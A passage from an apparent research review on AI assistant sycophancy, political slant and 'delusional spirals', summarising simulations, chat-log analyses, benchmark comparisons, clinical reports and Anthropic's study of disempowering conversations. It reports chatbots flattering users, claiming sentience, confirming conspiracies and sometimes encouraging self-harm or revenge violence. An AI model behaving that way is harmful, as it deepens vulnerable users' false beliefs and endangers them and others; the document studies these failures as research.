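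Potter and colleagues found this kind of selection of facts in the 18 models they examined. The models refused to answer questions about the harmful effects of Biden's policies 36% of the time, compared with 17% for Trump's. When asked about the benefits, they wrote an average of 170 words on Biden's policies and 147 on Trump's. The budget task gives some evidence that framing matters. But none of these experiments varied confidence or the suggested next step separately, so it is unclear how much either contributes.

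Keeping an oracle's answers short, as recommended in the 2012 warning, also makes the reader depend more on the system that chose the facts, because a short answer leaves out more. In this example, a borrower told only to "fix it" would have nothing to examine.

### Whether people act on advice

The influence premise covers actions as well as beliefs, and people say they act on what assistants tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, cites a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

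Some of these people may have done the same thing without the advice, like the user who had already decided to resign, so such reports can overstate the advice's influence. Measuring whether the advice left people better off also requires a comparison group, because people who ask for help at a bad moment often feel better a few weeks later anyway.

However, *Tailored to you* also cites Landes and colleagues (2026), who varied the quality of an AI's reasons for its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice. This protects people only as long as bad advice comes with bad reasons, and Wen and colleagues had already shown that training on human approval can make the justification for a wrong answer more convincing.

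The budget task is the closest of these studies to a real consultation. Participants had a decision to make, and 48% of them asked the model what it thought of their plan. They then shifted the plan toward the model's slant. But the city was imaginary, so the budget affected no one.

### When informing becomes steering

One objection to this evidence is that every useful answer influences someone. Even the neutral version in Fisher's experiment moved supporters of both parties towards the liberal side on subjects such as the Lacey Act. It may have done so just by describing the subjects, since learning that a law combats illegal wildlife trafficking gives people a reason to support it.

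The objection is right that influence alone is not a fault, but the answer should depend on the facts. If 100 borrowers would do better with a fixed rate and 100 with a variable one, an informative assistant might recommend fixing to 90 of the first group and 20 of the second. A borrower who should fix is then 4.5 times as likely to get that recommendation as one who should not, so by Bayes' rule it should raise a borrower's confidence that fixing is better from 50% to about 82%.

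Another assistant might recommend fixing to 90 borrowers in each group and find suitable arguments for all of them. Its recommendation would contain no information, so it should leave a borrower's confidence at 50%. If she mistakes it for the informative assistant, her confidence will rise to 82%. She can't tell the two apart from her own conversation, because both would probably give her the same advice if she is someone who should fix. Researchers can tell them apart by asking the same question many times with different facts.

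To separate steering from sycophancy, they can also vary what the borrower seems to want. A steering assistant would recommend fixing either way.

Good advice should depend on a person's circumstances and values. For example, a borrower who could not afford higher payments has more reason to choose a fixed rate than one with large savings. But an assistant that tells everyone not to mix bleach with ammonia is not steering them, because the danger is the same for everyone.

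The test also requires knowing which choice is better, and in politics people disagree about that. Hewitt and colleagues propose a standard that avoids the problem by judging how views change instead of where they end up. They compare an assistant's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If talking to an assistant shifts opinion in the same direction as this process, that is some evidence that the assistant informs people.

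Across the 65 proposals they tested, Hewitt and colleagues found a positive association between the shifts in the deliberative polls and the shifts after conversations with assistants. They found no such association among people who had talked about travel. The deliberative polls also brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on the 10-point scale, but the conversations with assistants did not bring them closer. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be the reason, since an assistant may challenge people less than a group of fellow citizens would, but they did not test this.

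Agreement with a deliberative poll is reassuring but far from conclusive. Two processes can move people in the same direction for different reasons, and experts who write briefing materials may share the leanings of the text that models learn from. An assistant could also score worse because it gave better information than the poll did. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences case by case, and they consider it especially worrying if an assistant's influence differs from the poll's in a way that benefits its developer.

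A leaning that many assistants share is closer to the steering premise than sycophancy is, because it could push users with opposite views in the same direction. The models in Potter's study favoured Biden whether they were talking to his supporters or Trump's. But a model can lean consistently one way without aiming at any outcome, just as a thermometer can consistently read two degrees too high. The experiments with ordinary models did not test whether a model would keep pushing towards one outcome when the facts supported a different one. The null result of Aldahoul and colleagues also suggests that the default political leaning is too weak to have much effect on anyone, at least in a three-minute conversation.

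## Delusions and harmful plans built up in conversation

Most of the experiments so far ended after a single conversation, but some people have talked to an assistant for weeks and become certain of things that nobody around them believes. The usual explanation is that the user offers an idea, the assistant affirms and expands it, and the user returns with more confidence and a larger idea, which the assistant affirms in turn. Researchers call this loop a delusional spiral.

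*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) retells press reports about Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who was using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to cut ties with his family and take more of a drug. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental discovery in mathematics. Both men eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering them but continued to spiral into delusion.

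Newspapers often call this "AI psychosis", but most of the evidence concerns delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. Psychosis also includes hallucinations and disorganised speech.

### How a perfectly rational user can spiral

It would be natural to think that only a careless or unwell person could fall into such a loop. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a mathematical model of a user who never makes an error of reasoning. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and the model describes her conversation with these quantities:

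- *H* is the state of the world, 1 if vaccines are safe and 0 if they are dangerous. In the simulations it is always 1.
- *p*ₜ(*H*) is the user's belief about *H* before round *t*.
- *H*\*ₜ is the opinion she voices in that round, drawn at random according to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 60% chance of saying so.
- *D* is the evidence the chatbot could mention in that round, such as two news reports.
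- ρₜ is the chatbot's reply, which makes a claim about one of the reports.
- π is the probability that a reply is sycophantic.

In an impartial reply, the chatbot picks one report at random and describes it truthfully. In a sycophantic reply, it makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

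*p*ₜ₊₁(*H*) ∝ *p*ₜ(*H*) × Σ *p*′(ρₜ | *D*) *p*(*D* | *H*)

The sum runs over all the evidence the chatbot might have had, and *p*′ is the user's model of how the chatbot chooses its replies. At first she assumes the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues gave each report a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth. A worrying report therefore has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. Each worrying report multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5.

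Suppose she starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous and happens to open with a worry. A sycophantic reply mentions a worrying report, which multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5 and raises her belief to 60%. She is now more likely than not to voice the worry again. If she does, a second such reply raises her belief to 69%, and a third raises it to 77%. The replies have taught her nothing about vaccines, because the chatbot would have reassured her if she had sounded confident.

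Once she has heard twelve more worrying reports than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of π. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened; the settings imply a rate below 1%. The rate was significantly higher even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all were. In that case, the conversation contains no information about vaccines, and users become certain of one view or the other depending on what they said early on.

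False claims alone do not explain the result. When the chatbot instead made up claims at random, without regard to the user's opinion, it also produced some spirals, but fewer at every level of π above zero.

### Making the chatbot truthful and the user wary

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first prevents the chatbot from saying anything false but lets it choose which of the two true reports to mention. An impartial chatbot would mention a worrying report 40% of the time. When the user voices a worry, a truthful sycophant can mention a worrying report whenever there is at least one, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. When she sounds confident, it mentions a worrying report only if both are worrying, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time.

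If her belief in danger is *b*, the chance that the next report is worrying is then 0.16 + 0.48*b*, which passes one half when *b* reaches about 71%. Below that point the reports tend to pull her back towards the truth, but above it they tend to push her further away, even though each one is true. Three unlucky rounds at the start could be enough to take her past it. With no limit on the number of rounds, these settings imply that about 15% of users would become 99% sure of the falsehood. In the simulations, the remedy reduced spirals but did not eliminate them.

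The second remedy is to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She begins with no idea how sycophantic it is, and estimates π and *H* together. If the replies match her opinions too closely, she stops trusting them. Spirals became much rarer, but for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5 they remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. The rate fell at higher values of π because heavy sycophancy is easy to notice.

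Even combining both remedies, by having a wary user talk to a truthful sycophant, left spirals more common than the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. A truthful sycophant was more effective against her than a lying one, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of bias than invented ones.

The remaining danger to the wary user is small, however, because a general result in probability theory limits how often someone who reasons correctly can be badly wrong. If she starts at 50%, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood only about 1% of the time, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases are slight, but note that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

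The model leaves out much of what happens to real users. Its user hears only from the chatbot, while most people also hear from friends, doctors and newspapers. She also never loses sleep or falls in love with the chatbot. The simulations show that a spiral does not require bad reasoning, but they cannot show how often real spirals arise this way. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people grew more confident in wrong guesses when a chatbot chose true examples to fit those guesses, which is some evidence from humans for one part of the mechanism.

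### What nineteen users' conversations contain

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied real spirals using the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. They obtained some of the logs through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

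The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as express a suicidal thought. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply the codes to every message. These are some of the results:

| What the message does | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot shows at least one marker of sycophancy | More than 80% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
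| Chatbot sums up what the user has said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

The first figure needs some care, because it is more than 70% in a chart of averages across participants, and the markers include summing up what the user has said, which a good listener also does. The grand claims are more telling. Chatbots often restated a user's idea, praised it and said it had enormous implications. A chatbot told one user that a passing thought was the sort of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

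About half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of AI sentience. Every user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one log the chatbot encouraged this by claiming to have feelings or be conscious. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a living version of a character.

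Affection and claims of sentience tended to occur together. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. This could mean romance keeps people talking, or that people who are already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to express romantic interest.

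Moore and colleagues checked by hand every user message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed that 69 were about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot often acknowledged the user's pain, and in 56.4% of cases it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help. In 9.9% of cases it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

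The responses to violent thoughts were worse. After the 82 confirmed messages in which users voiced such thoughts, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged the thoughts in 33.3%. Another passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which may be a mistake, since it almost matches the figure for discouragement. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to bring her back first, then endorsed revenge if he still wanted it.

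These numbers come from 19 severe cases and are not evidence about typical users. Every user had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the sample was certain to contain them. The coding is also imperfect. Gemini's labels matched the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a test sample, and the researchers rejected 51 of the 133 messages it had originally marked as violent. They do not report checking every chatbot reply by hand in the same way, so the figure of a third depends partly on Gemini's labels.

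### Which side keeps the spiral going

Even a complete log doesn't show whether the chatbot led the user or merely followed. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used conversations from 19 people who had experienced delusions to test whether each side's delusional messages help predict the other's. In their model, every delusional message gives a push to later messages, and the push fades over time. The pushes add up:

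log-odds that the next message is delusional = α + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂

Here α is the speaker's starting tendency. The two *z* terms are what remains of earlier pushes, one for those from the speaker's own messages and one for those from the other side's, and each β is the strength of that kind of push. The table shows the four estimates, with the average effect converted from log-odds into a multiple of the odds. Half-lives are measured in messages sent by whoever receives the push.

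| Direction of influence | Strength (β) | Half-life | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 messages | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 messages | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 messages | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 messages | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message affects the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's effect on the user starts weaker and lasts longer. Over a whole conversation, the largest effect is that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Language models write each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, so a chatbot that has already claimed to be conscious is likely to repeat the claim.

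This complicates the idea that sycophancy alone drives spirals. A chatbot that stopped echoing the user might still continue a delusion by staying consistent with its own earlier replies. Mehta and colleagues therefore suggest testing both whether assistants avoid bad answers and whether they can recover after giving one.

A model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the data much better than one in which it did not, but this does not prove that the chatbot's replies caused users' delusional messages. Mehta and colleagues labelled each message only as delusional or not, so a user who is becoming more unwell might show it in ways that the labels miss but the chatbot responds to. The chatbot's reply would then predict the user's next delusional message without having caused it. The researchers acknowledge that unmeasured causes and labelling errors could affect their results. They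 could not settle the matter with an experiment, because trying to induce severe delusions would be unethical.

### Putting other models in the same conversations

Researchers can experiment on the models instead. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from the conversations of 18 such users. They had a different model write the next reply to each excerpt, and used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours. They repeated this at each of the user's turns, always going back to the original conversation, so a model's good answer never changed what came next.

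| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |

The table is weak evidence that the models improved on the original replies. The researchers picked the excerpts because those replies were bad, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o had produced most of the original replies, yet it did far better when run again. The missing memory and system prompt may also have contributed to the better results. The comparison between the new GPT-4o run and GPT-5.4 is fairer, and it still shows a large improvement.

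Newer or larger models were not always safer. GPT-4o showed more delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed more of the relationship-building behaviours than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Letting models reason before answering made little difference. In its written reasoning, one Qwen model often justified its replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play, even though the original user was sincere.

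Replies were worse in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before the excerpts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A safety test of one message, or even twenty, can therefore miss failures that appear much later. This fits the old advice not to hold long conversations with an oracle and to reset it between answers, although the researchers did not test resetting as a remedy.

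*DelusionEval* accessed its models through an API, which lets programmers send text directly to a model. Most people use a website or an app instead, where the developer may add instructions, filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the API and half through the ordinary chat interface. The model Kimi K2 played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into the chat interface by hand.

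ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it also referred users to help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and the chat interface was worse. Researchers therefore can't assume that API tests overstate or understate the bad behaviour users encounter.

In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as ChatGPT-5. As a conversation went on, ChatGPT-5 also suggested outside help more often, while ChatGPT-4o did so less. But ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn, and it could fail to notice that a story was implausible. When the simulated user kept typing while claiming to be in an ambulance and then in hospital, ChatGPT-5 went along with it.

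The results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good on the same prompts. By October the ratio had reversed under the same model name. The audit was small, its user was artificial, and its human graders agreed only moderately. Even so, a change this large means a safety result for a named model may not hold for the version people use two months later.

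### Reports from patients and their families

Clinical reports can show what happened outside the conversation. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the largest collection here, 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. The affected users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others wrote the rest.

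Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions. Grandiose beliefs appeared in 58 of these and persecutory beliefs in 35. Of the 102, 50 described the chatbot validating the user's beliefs. Validation may have gone unreported in the others, since no standard set of questions covered it. More than half of all the accounts described social isolation, a third described the breakdown of a relationship, and about a sixth described losing a job. Only eight described a recovery.

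Interviews give a better idea of how these spirals develop. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through one. Their conversations often began with practical or creative tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or work on grand theories. Some people came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority. Some then acted outside the conversation, for example by pursuing patents, contacting outsiders or publicising work they had done with the chatbot. Participants described disruptions including lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

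Individual medical cases can involve several possible causes at once. *You're Not Crazy* (2025), by Joseph Pierre and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old woman with previous diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis. After long conversations with a chatbot and too little sleep, she believed she could communicate with her dead brother, and the chatbot told her that she was not crazy. She recovered with treatment. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that her symptoms returned three months later, after she had gone back to the chatbot and lost sleep while travelling. Her psychiatrist had also let her resume her medication for attention deficit and depression. The timing suggests that the chatbot contributed to the relapse, but the lost sleep and the medication may have contributed too.

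In another case, described in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) attribute a manic episode in a man in his thirties to drugs. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. An assistant that talks a patient out of accepting treatment can do serious harm even if it did not help cause the illness.

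*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with grandiose delusions and hallucinations. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and a fast heart rate and had not slept at all for a week, so her doctors investigated physical causes extensively.

Hospital records avoid some of the problems of volunteered reports. PsyPost describes a Danish study that searched the psychiatric notes of an entire region, and Moore and colleagues report that it found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Doctors wrote these notes during ordinary care, before anyone was studying the subject. But the notes record chatbot use only when a patient mentioned it and a doctor thought it worth writing down.

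Much of this evidence comes from overlapping sources. The Human Line Project supplied Morrin's reports and many of the chat logs, and Moore, Mehta and *DelusionEval* draw on the same conversations. These studies agree partly because they describe the same people, so their cases cannot be added together.

### Deaths, violence and lawsuits

Moore and colleagues mention the widely reported deaths of two teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, had used Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, and his mother sued the company in 2024. Adam Raine, aged 16, had used ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in 2025. In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI. The allegations included dependency, delusions and suicide.

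Chandra and colleagues cite press reports that link severe spirals to at least 14 deaths and count five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. These links mean that the people who died had been in such spirals, but they don't establish what caused the deaths. The researchers who mention these lawsuits cite the complaints, which give the plaintiffs' side. None of these researchers cites a ruling that a chatbot caused a death.

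There is less evidence about violence. *DelusionEval* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from August 2025 about a murder-suicide in Old Greenwich by a troubled man who had been using a chatbot. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026), a forensic psychiatrist in California told *The New York Times* that she had evaluated roughly 30 people on violent felony charges in a year, and that a chatbot had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crime. This is one expert's judgement about people already facing charges, so it does not show how often chatbot use leads to violence.

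Among the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, four from relatives or others described a death by suicide, and five described harm to other people. Nobody verified these accounts independently.

Companies have changed their products in response to such cases. In August 2025, OpenAI described plans to make ChatGPT more empathetic, direct users to crisis services and send human reviewers some conversations that indicated a risk of physical harm. Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. In December, 42 state attorneys general asked developers for further safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Kirgis and colleagues say that companies tend to dismiss the most extreme cases as individual tragedies. The new safeguards show that developers can reduce a risk, but they are not evidence that a chatbot caused any particular death.

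### How much of the harm comes from the answers

Someone who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and develop grand theories, and a chatbot is always available to discuss them. Long conversations could then be a symptom of the illness rather than its cause. People have also had delusions about new technology for at least a century. A 1919 paper described patients who believed a machine was controlling them through invisible wires. Mehta and colleagues point out that radio and television shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

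Earlier psychiatric illness is common among the people who report harm, but it does not explain every case. Morrin and colleagues found a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 32.4% of accounts, which is probably too low because the form for relatives did not ask about diagnoses. Among people who wrote about themselves, 54.7% had a previous diagnosis, although only 8.4% had a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

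A chatbot may be a cause of a user's delusions even if the user had been ill before. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and invented facts to produce delusions. On this account, a vulnerable person who became delusional might have stayed well with a different adviser.

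Users also steer their chatbots. One person in Moore's study asked a chatbot to write a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then refined the message and pasted it into many conversations. The chatbot replied that the user had built a kind of consciousness. The user had worked hard to get that answer, but the chatbot had also contributed by writing the message and then treating the message's effect as a discovery.

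The most helpful addition to these studies would be a comparison group of people similar to those who spiralled, who used a chatbot just as heavily and stayed well. None of the studies has one, so they can't show whether flattery, claims of sentience or long sessions are more common in spirals than in other heavy use. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that would compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records.

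In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April but began withdrawing it within days, so that version alone cannot explain six months of cases. ChatGPT also gained memory across conversations that April, and it was gaining users. The survey opened in August, and people may have been more likely to report recent events.

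Assistants can also help people who are unwell or mistaken. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a chatbot designed for therapy improved more than those on a waiting list. Costello's experiment used a chatbot to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, although such beliefs are very different from clinical delusions. Whether talking to a chatbot about personal or implausible things causes harm therefore depends on how it replies.

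In the logs, assistants affirmed delusions, claimed to be conscious and sometimes encouraged violence. *DelusionEval* found that other models often replied better to the same messages, so the users' messages did not make these replies inevitable. Developers can fairly be held responsible for the replies, but the evidence cannot yet show how many of these users would have stayed well if the replies had been better.

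Different users arrived at the same belief, but that doesn't show that chatbots steered them toward it. Among the accounts with delusions, 46.1% involved the idea that AI is conscious, more than any other theme. That subject comes up naturally when someone talks to a machine for months, and the form for relatives asked specifically whether the person thought the AI was conscious or alive. In Chandra's model, a chatbot can also cause a spiral without steering users toward a particular belief. It never tries to convince anyone of anything, yet when every reply is sycophantic, half its users end up certain of a falsehood and the other half certain of the truth.

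## How often this happens in ordinary use

Researchers need a random sample of all users' conversations to estimate how common delusional spirals and similar harms are, and the companies that run the assistants hold that data. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published estimates for their own users.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic led both this work and the 2023 study of sycophancy in assistants.

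The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation could give a user false beliefs, value judgements that are not really the user's own, or a plan of action that goes against the user's values. They call this disempowerment potential. They measured the potential because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or does next. Anthropic illustrates the three kinds with someone deciding whether to quit a job:

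- Reality distortion: Claude gives her a wrong idea of how well she would suit other jobs.
- Value judgement distortion: she starts to put job titles and pay above the creative fulfilment she actually cares about.
- Action distortion: Claude drafts a cover letter that stresses qualifications she is unsure of, and she sends it as written.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that had little bearing on the question, such as requests to fix code, or in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For example, an assistant that lets a mistaken statistic pass shows mild reality distortion potential, while one that confirms a delusion shows severe potential.

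Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that it had happened, such as a user reporting that they had acted on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written. The mild and moderate rates below are approximate.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
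| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and roughly 720 of them, or one in ten, showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. For actions, the share was about one in fifty. The 0.048% includes moderate conversations, so comparing it with the 0.076% for severe ones doesn't show that most severe conversations distorted someone's beliefs.

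Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to go back and tell Claude. Some of the signs may also make the figures too high, since a user may regret a message only because the recipient took it badly, and might have sent something similar without Claude's help.

Rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. For software development, which accounted for about 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. Rates rose with signs that the user was vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

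### What Claude did in these conversations

When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it most often did so by validating what the user already believed. In one group of severe conversations, it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy against the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Next most often, it made falsely precise claims about things nobody can know. Outright fabrication was rare. The distortion most often concerned what another person thought or felt, which Claude had to judge from the user's account.

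With value judgements, Claude typically judged people in the user's life, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". With actions, it typically wrote complete scripts. Some users got dozens of ready-to-send romantic messages in a single conversation, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. These rankings of the most common patterns are rough, because the researchers had Opus code summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of each conversation.

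Users mostly got what they asked for with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and they rarely pushed back on the answer. In most conversations with reality distortion potential, the user built on each confirmation and the claims grew, much as in a delusional spiral. Conversations about values and actions were usually steadier, with users returning for help with one decision after another. Anthropic concludes that users were not passively manipulated, and that making Claude less sycophantic would help but not be enough.

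This is a fair account of who started the exchange, but it is less useful for deciding who is responsible for the result. Someone who asks whether her partner is manipulative wants an accurate judgement, and she may have no way to tell whether the one she gets is mistaken.

The finding doesn't support the steering premise, since Claude's influence mostly followed the user's lead. But it doesn't rule steering out, because the researchers did not count how often Claude gave each verdict, such as telling people to leave a partner.

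### Counting something rare

When something is rare, even a small error rate can distort the count. The 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated one in 200 of the conversations it read as severe, it would have produced about 550 false alarms, nearly half of the total.

To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But a difference of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The sample also deliberately included many serious cases, so the check does not show how often Opus wrongly flags ordinary conversations.

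The first-stage Haiku filter lowers the count by missing some cases: in a separate test, it threw out 11.7% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not high-precision estimates. The rates are best read as orders of magnitude, and the difference between the rates for conversations about relationships and those about software is more reliable than any single rate.

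### Users' ratings, and a rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so to track changes over a longer period the researchers used 563,612 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over this period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

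There are several possible explanations:

- Claude may have changed. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, whereas a new model's behaviour should change the figures at once.
- People may have used Claude for different things. High-risk subjects did become more common, but the rates within those subjects rose too.
- Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude as they got used to it.
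- Different people may have been giving feedback. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users may have sent fewer complaints about them, so personal conversations would make up more of what remained.

Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations and suspect that several are true. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the users or the feedback changed. If the growth premise is true, we would expect a rise as models improve, but this rise is poor evidence for the premise because so much else changed at the same time.

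Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this was true of all three kinds. The pattern held across topics, so it can't be fully explained by people who ask for advice rating more generously than programmers.

However, timing could account for up to about four points of the gap. The researchers compared these conversations with the average for the whole period, about 80%, but approval of all conversations rose from 76% in the first month to 84% in the last, and the flagged conversations were more common later. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, either.

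Users gave well below average ratings to conversations with signs that they had acted or judged against their own values. These signs were often expressions of regret. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A developer training on such ratings would therefore get some warning about messages that users regret, but little about false beliefs.

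### What the preference model rewarded

Since users seem to like these conversations, a preference model might learn to reward them. To test this, the researchers wrote 3,600 conversations with Claude's help and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose among them by best-of-N sampling.

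Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. The preference model did not strongly favor such replies, as the thumbs ratings alone might have suggested it would, but it did not discourage them either. The pressure described in the selection premise therefore depends on how a developer builds the preference model. Training an assistant with this one would probably not change the problem much, at least on prompts like these, which the researchers selected to be difficult.

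One of the prompts shows how debatable the label "disempowering" can be. A tired user has a report due at five, has not eaten by early afternoon and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". In one reply, the assistant tells the user to stop and eat at once. In the other, it gives much the same advice, then says that the user knows their situation best and asks what seems doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts that people would choose the first reply about 73% of the time. The study counts the first reply as disempowering, but it is hard to see what harm it would do.

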